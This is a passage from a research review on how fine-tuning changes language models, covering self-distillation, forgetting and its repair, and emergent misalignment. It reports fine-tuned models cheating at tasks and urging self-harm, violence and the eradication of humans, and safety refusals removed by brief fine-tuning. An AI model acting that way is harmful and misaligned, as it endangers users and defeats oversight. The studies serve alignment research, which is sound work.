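| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 35.3% | 66.8% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 49.8% | 71.9% |
| Medical reasoning | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 56.6% | 72.3% |

After SFT on chemistry, IFEval fell by 39 points and MMLU by only 7, a milder version of the pattern in Shi and colleagues' models. With SDFT, IFEval fell by 7.5 points and MMLU by 1. But Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings only by its score on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that SFT can be competitive with SDFT when the settings are chosen for retention as well.

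Another experiment shows how closely this view overlaps with the first. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes long reasoning before it answers, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, responses averaged about 4,200 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. This model would not have written such short answers, so learning their form and moving away from its own outputs are the same change here. An experiment that separated the two would need training answers that match the model's usual form but are improbable in other ways.

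SDFT can also teach students wording that only makes sense for the teacher. Students sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." because the teacher had a text in its prompt, although they had none. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly stopped this. SDFT takes about four times as long as SFT, and a 3-billion-weight model learned less from it than from SFT, presumably because small models make poor use of an example in the prompt. SDFT also had trouble teaching a model to write out its reasoning if the model didn't already do so, because the method keeps the model close to its initial way of writing.

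### Weaker results from later tests

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-use experiment with four other models and got much less consistent results from SDFT. Llama-3.1-8B kept its IFEval score (54.0% before, 53.6% after) but didn't learn the new task, on which its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. Qwen3-8B-Base learned the task, but its IFEval score fell from 40.8% to 17.1%, compared with 33.1% after SFT. This model had no instruction tuning to begin with, so it is a less direct test.

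Zhu and colleagues propose gold-conditioned distillation, a variant that uses less compute, in which the student generates no text. Both copies read the good answer from the training set token by token, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point instead of treating only the given token as right. This beat SFT on tool use in all four models, but in three of them it left IFEval scores slightly lower than SFT did, so matching the teacher's probabilities alone doesn't seem to protect instruction following.

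Training on the model's own text doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a relative of SDFT called SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback such as error messages instead of a correct answer. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that SDPO can speed up learning the new task but fails to prevent forgetting and can collapse on unfamiliar inputs.

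Reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's abilities when developers apply it in several long stages. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that GLM-5's developers ended its training with a round of distillation to recover abilities that had declined during successive stages of reinforcement learning. The student wrote the text, and an earlier version of the same model was the teacher.

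## Fourth view: the model infers a general character from narrow examples

On the fourth view, fine-tuning on narrow examples changes a language model's representation of who is writing, which changes its answers to unrelated questions. The model forms this representation during pretraining, because the text comes from many kinds of writers and can't be predicted well without it. Similarly, someone who gets bad medical advice from an acquaintance may stop trusting that person about money as well, because the advice is also evidence about the person.

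One way to make this precise is to treat the model as a mixture of characters:

p(y | x) = Σ P(c) p(y | x, c)

The sum runs over characters c. P(c) is the weight of each character, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that this character gives answer y to prompt x. Suppose the model starts with 99% of the weight on a careful assistant and 1% on a careless one. The careful assistant answers a coding request with insecure code 5% of the time, and the careless one does so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the careless assistant by 10, so three such answers raise its probability from 1% to 91%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would have written it, and the odds would not change.

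Fine-tuning lowers the loss rather than performing this calculation, and putting more weight on the careless assistant lowers the loss on every insecure example. P(c) resembles the answer-type prior, but a character affects the content of answers as well as their form.

### Insecure code and the security-course control

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answer to an ordinary coding request contains insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the fine-tuned model's answers to questions unrelated to programming told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, or advocated eradicating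 humans.

Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave such answers only 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that they fixed in advance.

The most important control used nearly the same code but changed the request so that the user wanted insecure code for a security course. Training on this version produced little of the broad misalignment. The mixture-of-characters view predicts this result, because a careful assistant would also write insecure code for such a course.

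The referees disagreed about what the control shows, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* released with the paper. One thought it was evidence that fine-tuning in effect infers the motives behind an answer and strengthens them. Another suggested that the mention of a course is just a strong benign cue, which the model responds to without representing anyone's intent. The control doesn't show which explanation is right, because it changes both the apparent intent and the wording of the prompt.

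The control also doesn't always replicate. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the two datasets, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the security-course version 4.5% to 8.0%. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a more sensitive measurement. On 69% of 75 test prompts, the first training step on insecure code favored misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code with the course framing. This difference was about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. A step on harmless chat favored misaligned answers more than a step on insecure code did.

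Emergent misalignment is uncommon in some collections of open models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

### Harmless facts and fictional characters

Betley and colleagues later found that harmless facts can change a model's manner too. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use, and the model took on a broad 19th-century persona (described in Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, *Homeopathic Learning*, 2026). In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, 90 examples were enough to produce a persona.

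A bird's name is only a few words long and contains no old-fashioned prose to copy, but it suggests when the speaker lived. That would explain why the model's behavior also changed on other subjects.

The effect is much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, all answered with obsolete bird names. At most 10% of the models' general answers to Michael had a 19th-century character. Adding 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with modern names, raised the rate for Michael to 72% in Qwen and 77% in Gemma, while the rate for other users stayed low. Their explanation is that a model trained only on obsolete names can associate them with the task of naming birds. The modern examples rule this out, so the model associates the old names with Michael instead. The rates may be too high because the language model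 that judged the answers was lenient.

Even training a model on matters of taste can lead to misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became more likely to give misaligned answers, while training on popular preferences had no such effect.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether models also pick up traits from fictional characters. The training set had 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper reacts to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. When the model was trained only on harmless stories, the rate after an insult was 0.9%.

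In a second experiment, the helper's body language in the stories suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, although the helper never said so and gave good advice about them. After training on these stories, another model, Kimi-K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Nobody in the stories makes that choice, so the model can't have copied it.

Models also picked up habits more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. This supports the idea that traits spread between similar characters, but it doesn't quite fit the claim that examples are evidence about the speaker, because the speaker here is an assistant writing a story on request, as an ordinary assistant would. *Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the "persona selection model", a version of the fourth view from researchers at Anthropic. The result better fits a looser version in which the model's representations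 of its own character and of similar people overlap, so that training on one also changes the other.

### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise remain a good assistant. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with general misalignment and found the general one much easier to reach. Soligo's group compared the two solutions on efficiency, which is how much a solution lowers the loss for the size of its weight change, and stability, which is how well it still works after small disturbances to the weights.

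An invented example shows how both could favor the broad solution. Suppose a weight g adds g to the log-odds of a bad answer on every question, while a weight m adds 0.3m on medical questions only. Training has to raise the log-odds on medical questions by 5. The narrow solution leaves g at 0 and raises m to 16.7. Gradient descent from zero raises g to 4.6 and m to 1.4, because g has more effect on the loss. This broad solution changes the weights less than a third as much as the narrow one, but it also raises the log-odds on every other question by 4.6. It is also more stable. A disturbance one-tenth the size of the weight change could undo at most 0.5 of the 5-point increase in the broad solution, compared with 1.7 in the narrow one.

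The result depends on the model's signal for "medical question" being weak compared with its signal for what all questions share. In Clarke and colleagues' small models, the task-specific signal seems to be the stronger one, since training on obsolete bird names alone had little effect outside the task. Larger models may represent the speaker more strongly, which would make them more likely to learn the broad solution, but these experiments don't test that.

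Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no pair of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and clearly better behavior on other subjects than the other. This is only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that training doesn't often reach the narrow solution by accident.

However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models master the target task before they become broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. This need not contradict the idea that the broad change is easier, because the same shift in log-odds can show up later on prompts where the behavior was initially rarer, as in the earlier example of one-sentence answers.

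If a single trait drives the behavior everywhere, its rates inside and outside the training subject should also rise together. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that they do. They fine-tuned five models from four families to give unsafe or sycophantic answers, with many different settings, and fitted

Φ⁻¹(p_other) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained and p_other are the rates of the behavior on the trained subject and on another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all the models well, with an R² of at least 0.9 in 14 pairs. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were weaker for unsafe answers (median R² of 0.67) than for sycophancy (0.94).

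The slope β depends on which layers training can change. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself questions was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A model can therefore learn the same unsafe medical behavior with less spread to other topics, so the broad solution isn't inevitable. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

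### Removing and adding a persona subspace

The most direct causal test of the fourth view is Nadaf's, which used Qwen2.5-14B, an instruction-tuned model. The method looks for a representation of the speaker before any harmful training takes place:

1. The model reads the same answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious.
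2. Because the answer is identical, the difference between the model's internal activations reflects the described speaker and not the text.
3. Repeating this with many answers gives four main directions of difference for each of four subjects, out of 5,120 dimensions. The sets for different subjects overlap about 650 times as much as random ones would.

If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors along these directions, replacing an activation h with h − UUᵀh removes its components along them. Nadaf did this at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice and tried several related interventions. The table shows how often the resulting models gave misaligned answers.

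| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions from activations during training | 27.7% fell to 0.0% | 27.5% with random directions removed |
| Remove them from activations after training | Misalignment fell by 36% | No reduction with random directions |
| Add them to the model without fine-tuning | Rose with the dose, up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |
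| Remove them from the weight gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% with ordinary gradients |

These results suggest that the model already had a representation that can make it broadly misaligned, and that harmful training uses it. The gradient result is harder to interpret. It may mean that training can change how strongly the model uses these directions without writing to them directly. But the gradient runs trained only two kinds of weight matrix, while the activation runs trained seven, so the two interventions aren't directly comparable.

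A more serious problem with the fall to 0% is that the model trained without these directions also failed to learn the bad advice, with its score on the narrow behavior falling from 0.90 to 0. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice has nothing to generalize, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions affect only generalization. Adding the directions to the original model is better evidence because it involves no training.

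Nadaf also tested a prediction that distinguishes this view from simple overwriting. If examples are evidence about a character, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one. Training on a mixture of the four subjects raised the probability of misaligned answers more than combining four separately trained models did. The mixture also led to a higher rate of misaligned written answers, 26.9% compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but this difference could be due to chance.

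Models' written reasoning is another kind of evidence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect advice. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. The models rewarded for incorrect advice sometimes adopted other personas, including a "bad boy" persona and one called "AntiGPT", and did so on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

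### Similarity between prompts as a rival explanation

Ordinary generalization might explain the spread without any character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a fine-tuned model behaves badly on prompts that resemble its training prompts, and less so on others. They collected 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and recorded the original model's activations on each. The distance from the training data was

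d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

where h(x) is the activation for prompt x and μ is the average activation over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful data and had another model score how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts further from the training data got less evil answers.

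This figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best correlation. For three of the four datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which could make harmful answers easier to give.

The format of the data also mattered. For example, Li and colleagues rewrote a question about musical taste as a request for a program that returns a favorite kind of music. Changes like this kept the content of the examples but lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The character view is consistent with this result if people's advice reveals more about them than their code does, but it doesn't predict how large the drop should be.

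Li and colleagues also found that different datasets don't always produce the same internal change. In a version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice, removing the main direction of misalignment lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing instead the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. This is strong evidence against a single "evil" direction that all harmful training strengthens.

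They also argue that fine-tuning differs from adopting a persona, because models instructed to be evil showed an average correlation with distance of only −0.08. But the correlation differed greatly between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where it was about the same as after fine-tuning.

A question's distance from the training data can help predict whether it will get a bad answer, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to hostility toward humans rather than just other careless mistakes. The distance and character explanations are compatible if a model learns a harmful character but expresses it more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

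### Misalignment scores and lost ability

A damaged model may give wrong or confused answers that a judge mistakes for malice. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, recommends that researchers list other explanations, such as confusion, role-play or lost capability, and measure the model's general ability before and after training.

Domingues and colleagues did this for eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on questions outside the training subject. If r₀ is the rate of a behavior before training and r the rate afterwards, their score is

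Δ = (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

A rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5 because it is half of the largest possible increase, from 20% to 100%. The measure of ability was the average score on three tests: science questions, school mathematics and IFEval.

Ministral-3-14B had the highest misalignment score, 0.57, but also lost 6.7 points of ability, so part of its score may come from that loss. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much (5.9 points) but scored only 0.22. Llama-3.3-70B lost 1.7 points and scored 0.31, while Qwen3-8B gained a point and scored 0.24. Lost ability therefore doesn't account for the whole effect. It could still affect some measures, such as hallucination, where a model that knows less will look worse.

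These results are also evidence against the idea that training strengthens a single evil character. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior. If training strengthens characters, it must strengthen different ones in different cases.

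### Inoculation prompting

If a model changes its general character to explain the training answers, an instruction that already explains them should make the change unnecessary. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and removing it after training, a method they call inoculation prompting. The method greatly reduced misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, cheating at tests and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behavior and showed it without the instruction.

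The meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction describing an assistant whose code often has subtle errors also worked, but a very similar one that mentioned writing code but not errors did not. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), published at about the same time, reports that instructions inoculate better if they elicit the unwanted behavior more strongly before training.

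The SFT loss may explain this, because training changes the model most when the answers had a low probability. An instruction to be malicious makes harmful answers more probable, so training on them does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues showed that this can work through learned associations. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the same sentence in the prompt. Including that sentence limited the spread of Spanish about as well as including an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar test with "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

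However, Spanish and capital letters concern form, so the success of inoculation doesn't by itself favor the character view. Better evidence is that a general instruction about malice worked as an inoculation for both insecure code and odd musical tastes, although it mentions neither. It would not have worked if the model had learned only the form of those answers.

Inoculation may also leave the character in place under certain conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could still misbehave when prompts contained cues from their training. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to cheat at tasks under an inoculation prompt, and 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned. When they replaced 80% of the training set with ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the misalignment rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed near its original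 level under the normal prompt.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer a more general account of when a learned behavior stays tied to a prompt. They trained 120 models on four behaviors, each under 15 system prompts. Two of the behaviors, mentioning goblins and reasoning briefly, were harmless. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations under that prompt were from its activations under the default prompt, and how much stronger the learned behavior was under the training prompt than under others. The correlation between the two measures was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Behavior learned under a prompt close to the default spread more widely, which would explain why training under a prompt that describes an evil assistant can keep the behavior from appearing under other prompts.

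Zhao and colleagues also changed this distance directly. They first trained Qwen3-4B to respond to a "playful" prompt as it did to its default prompt, then taught it to cheat on coding tasks under the playful prompt. Without the first step, the model cheated 18.5 points more often under the playful prompt than under others, but with it, the difference disappeared.

### Where character and answer form part ways

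A shift in answer form explains changes in content least well. Domingues and colleagues paired 12 of their 13 datasets with controls that had the same prompts but good answers, and training on those controls produced almost no misalignment. A shift in answer form also doesn't explain why a model trained on bird names would take on a 19th-century manner, or why one trained on stories would avoid spreadsheets.

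An inferred character is a poor explanation for much of the damage to instruction following, and a learned habit of format is a simpler one. Shi and colleagues' biomedical models might have given short answers because they had become curt experts. But a curt expert could still begin or end a reply with a requested phrase, which takes only a few words, and those models usually failed to do so. And no plausible character would answer a trivia question with "True" or end an essay with four hash signs and a number.

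Harmful character and poor instruction following can also occur separately. Llama-3.3-70B became much more misaligned but lost less than two points on the three ability tests, while Shi and colleagues' models lost most of their ability to follow instructions after training on harmless biomedical answers. The models and training settings differed too much for a direct comparison.

Inoculation might still help with both. Adding "Answer in one sentence" to every biomedical question would explain the short answers, just as an instruction to write in capitals explains capital letters. If the model then kept its answers short only when given that instruction, it might learn the biomedical facts and still write a full letter when asked for one.

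## Is the lost behavior erased or only unused?

After biomedical training, SmolLM3 answered a request for a letter with a single sentence. That reply doesn't show whether the model had lost the ability to write a letter or had only stopped using it. An unused ability might come back after a small change, but an erased one has to be taught again.

Erased and unused behavior should respond differently to attempts at repair. If fine-tuning erased a set of facts, retraining on half of them should bring back only that half. If the facts are still in the weights, the same retraining should bring back the other half too, because the model mainly has to relearn how to answer that kind of question. In that case, a change inside the network that contains none of the facts might also bring them back.

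If a model recovers arbitrary facts that were not in the repair data, that is good evidence that it had retained them. The same test proves little for skills, because a model that has never written a letter can train on fifty letters and then write a new one. Testing for a skill requires giving the same repair training to a second model that never had the skill. If the damaged model recovers much faster than the second model learns, some of the skill survived.

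### Questions about invented people

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran the test on facts. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained a new language model in three stages:

1. The model read statements about 100,000 of these people.
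2. It learned to answer questions about the same people, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This was the old task.
3. It learned to answer questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared before. This was the new task.

Within the first 150 steps of the third stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old data, and tested it on the other half. After this retraining, copies from the first 150 steps got nearly 100% of the test questions right, and the copy from the end of training got 96%. These scores required the whole answer to be correct, while the earlier ones required only the first token to be correct.

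This is good evidence because the repair and test items don't overlap. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the repair data could not have taught the model the test answers, which must have survived in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and argue that the new training disrupted the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the task. The repair used half of the old data, covering a great many people, but the argument depends on the lack of overlap rather than the size of the repair.

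The old and new questions also had the same format, so a newly learned format doesn't easily explain why the model could no longer give the old answers.

Zheng and colleagues saw similar recoveries in chat models. After fine-tuning on a handful of examples had removed a Llama-2 model's refusals of harmful requests, training on ten refusals it had generated before that fine-tuning raised its safety score from 0% to about 99%. This test is convincing only if the repaired model still answers harmless requests, because ten examples might also teach a model to refuse almost everything. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B was trained on eight tasks in a row. Its accuracy on some earlier tasks dropped, occasionally to zero, and then recovered while it trained on later ones.

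### Freezing the lower layers

Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which each training stage moved the weights to find out where the damage happened. The first 150 steps of training on the new task moved the weights in nearly the same space as training on the old task had, and apparently undid that earlier training. Later steps moved them in a very different space, especially in the lower layers, which are closest to the input. They therefore tried keeping those layers fixed while training on the new task.

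| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Seven lower layers frozen, stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing did better than any other method that used no old data, but the model still failed on more than half of the old questions. Elastic weight consolidation hardly helped, and Zheng and colleagues found that its estimates of which weights matter did not identify the lower layers well.

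Freezing layers can also hinder learning. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B a series of new facts, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing only one layer, and only after the first batch of facts, raised the rate to 70.9%. On the sequence of eight tasks, freezing three layers raised the average final score from 47.4 to 53.2. Zheng and colleagues conclude that freezing more layers helps when the new examples resemble what the model already does, and that learning unfamiliar facts and formats requires changing more of the network.

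### A shared shift that hides old facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism for this kind of forgetting. They also used invented biographies, but divided the possible answers, such as cities, into two sets. Answers about people in group A came from the first set, and answers about people in group B came from the second. After the model had learned about both groups, they trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second set.

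Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in the data, and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both sets, recall declined slowly without the initial collapse.

All questions about, say, birth cities look alike to the model, so each training step on a new person also moves its internal activations for the old people. Early in training these movements all point the same way, toward the second set of answers. If z is the list of scores that the model gives to possible answers for an old fact a, its change after t steps is

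z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here c is the average change over all old facts about the same attribute, and v_a is the change specific to fact a. Subtracting c removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline. Like the answer-type prior in the earlier toy case, c adds the same amount on every prompt, but it favors certain answers rather than a certain form.

The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales the network's activations to a fixed size. When the shared shift is large, rescaling shrinks the parts that distinguish one person from another. Getting the new facts right eventually requires those parts, so further training reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again.

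Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on questions about real facts that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. The change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components of different sizes. Removing the largest component from each matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The largest component came from training on new facts, so removing it probably did not teach the model the old ones.

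Without this edit, the old facts came back when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. With the product facts, recall of the old facts kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact, yet the edit still restored most of what was missing. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name is a clue to its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reduces it. They tested only one pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, and the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

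### Vectors that call up a task

Instruction following is a skill, so the evidence for it has to take another form. When a prompt contains several worked examples of a task, a few attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) carry much of the information about which task it is. The sum of their outputs is a "function vector", a direction inside the network that calls up the task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, use the name "instruction vector" for the same thing and extract it in three steps:

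1. They run the model on prompts with ten worked examples and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, which usually makes the model fail, and replace the output of one head at a time with its recorded average.
3. They select the ten heads whose replacement most increases the probability of the right answer, and add up their averages.

They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks in a row and tested it on general questions in two forms. One form gives the model the start of a statement to complete, such as "The capital city of Japan is", and the other asks it to choose from a list of options. On average, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on the first form and fell by 10.2 on the second. The model seems to have kept the knowledge but become worse at using it as instructed.

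On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, the fine-tuned model scored 3%. Guessing would give about 20%, so the model had probably stopped giving the right kind of answer. Adding the initial model's instruction vector to the fine-tuned model's activations raised the score to 49%. A vector extracted from the fine-tuned model raised it to 47%, so nearly all of the recovery was possible without anything from the initial model. Each vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the individual answers.

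Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended this work to four models. In one case, adding the original vector raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector for the newly trained task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtraction is better evidence because it adds no information about HellaSwag and only removes some about the new task. But the recovery is modest, and for the added vector they report only the best result from five layers, which probably overstates the benefit. The recovery supports their claim that new functions overshadow old ones, but it doesn't rule out some overwriting.

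Worked examples in the prompt often didn't help, which suggests that the model needed more than a reminder of the task. After a series of classification tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat had lost about 35 points on HellaSwag when the prompt included five worked examples, compared with about 10 when it had none. Jiang and colleagues think the training had distorted how the model gets from examples to the right vector. A user who can change only the prompt may therefore be unable to reach an ability that the weights still contain.

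### Early suppression and later loss

The idea that fine-tuning covers old abilities without removing them goes back to Jain, Kirk and colleagues' *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They trained small networks to count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned them to count another. In some of the fine-tuning sets, the second letter always appeared once more than the first, so a network could keep counting the first and add one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the original counting. Jain and colleagues call the thin layer of new behavior a "wrapper".

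They also compared relearning a skill with learning it for the first time. They fine-tuned story-writing models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen a story with a twist. With the most thorough version of the fine-tuning, both kinds of model started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 300 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned models included twists in 69% or 81% of stories, depending on the learning rate, compared with 44% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests samples of only 16 stories, so they are rough estimates.

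In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues reported that models recovered fully only if they had not been fine-tuned for too long. They trained base versions of Llama-2 on general instructions for up to ten passes, then tried to restore each version with web text similar to its pretraining data. Early in the training, the restored models matched or beat the original scores on MMLU and ARC, and Zhang and colleagues called the earlier decline "pseudo forgetting". After about four passes for the 7-billion-weight model and two for the 13-billion-weight model, the web text no longer restored the full scores, and they called the remaining loss "actual forgetting". That loss was only a few points, and both tests were multiple-choice, so the result concerns knowledge and provides little evidence about writing letters or obeying formats.

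In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain why there might be two stages. They pretrained small transformers on an invented grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped writing with the other rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a passage and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

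The proposed explanation starts from Adam, a common optimizer that makes each update roughly as large as the learning rate η. If t updates all push a weight the same way, it moves by about ηt, so the number of updates needed to move it a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If they push in random directions, it moves by about η√t, and the number needed is proportional to 1/η². The loss of the old writing habit followed the 1/η rule, and the loss of the underlying representation followed the 1/η² rule. With a learning rate one-tenth as high, the habit would take 10 times as many updates to disappear and the representation 100 times as many.

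Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French. When they put French back into the data before about step 100, the model recovered it immediately, but later it recovered much less readily. Two existing code-writing models showed these two stages, an easily reversed loss followed by a more lasting one, only in some cases. The limit of about 100 steps applies to one small model and its settings, so we can't infer from it whether SmolLM3 was past the point of easy recovery after its 300 steps.

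### Repairs that may supply the missing ability

A successful repair doesn't always show that the ability survived, since the repair may have added it back. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven tasks each and tested them on nine general benchmarks, including IFEval. They split each weight change into components, as Palit and colleagues did, but kept the large ones and removed the many small ones. This reversed about 81% of the damage on average and kept 97% of the performance on the trained tasks.

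The repaired model consists of the initial weights plus the large components, so the recovered behavior may come from the initial weights. Palit and colleagues also needed the initial weights to work out what had changed, but they removed only one component per matrix.

The two studies also seem to attribute the lost behavior to opposite parts of the weight change. Both could be right if a few large components cause the early shift and many small ones accumulate as noise, which is roughly what the work on two timescales would predict. Applying both edits to the same damaged model would be a simple way to test this.

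In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached small extra networks to fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The networks brought the models' general scores to 93.4% of the original models' scores and preserved nearly all of what the models had learned in fine-tuning. But the researchers developed the networks using general questions with correct answers, so the networks may have added new ability as well as restoring access to ability the models still had. Attaching one to an undamaged model would help to separate these effects, because any improvement could not come from restoring something lost.

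It is especially hard to tell from quick recovery whether instruction following was erased, because models can learn it so easily. Hewitt and colleagues got base models to follow instructions passably by training them on a few hundred poems, or by applying three handwritten rules with no training. If a few hundred examples restore a damaged chat model's IFEval score, the original instruction tuning may have survived, or the model may have relearned to follow instructions using abilities it gained in pretraining.

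### From survival to use

Even with good evidence that a behavior survived fine-tuning, we can't predict much about what a deployed model will do. OLMo 2 1B still had most of the old facts after training on real products, but it stopped giving them, and more of the same training didn't help. If a user asks for a letter and gets one sentence, it doesn't help them that a vector could have produced the letter. Survival matters to developers because it may make the lost behavior easier to restore, and because behavior they have trained a model to avoid may also still be there.

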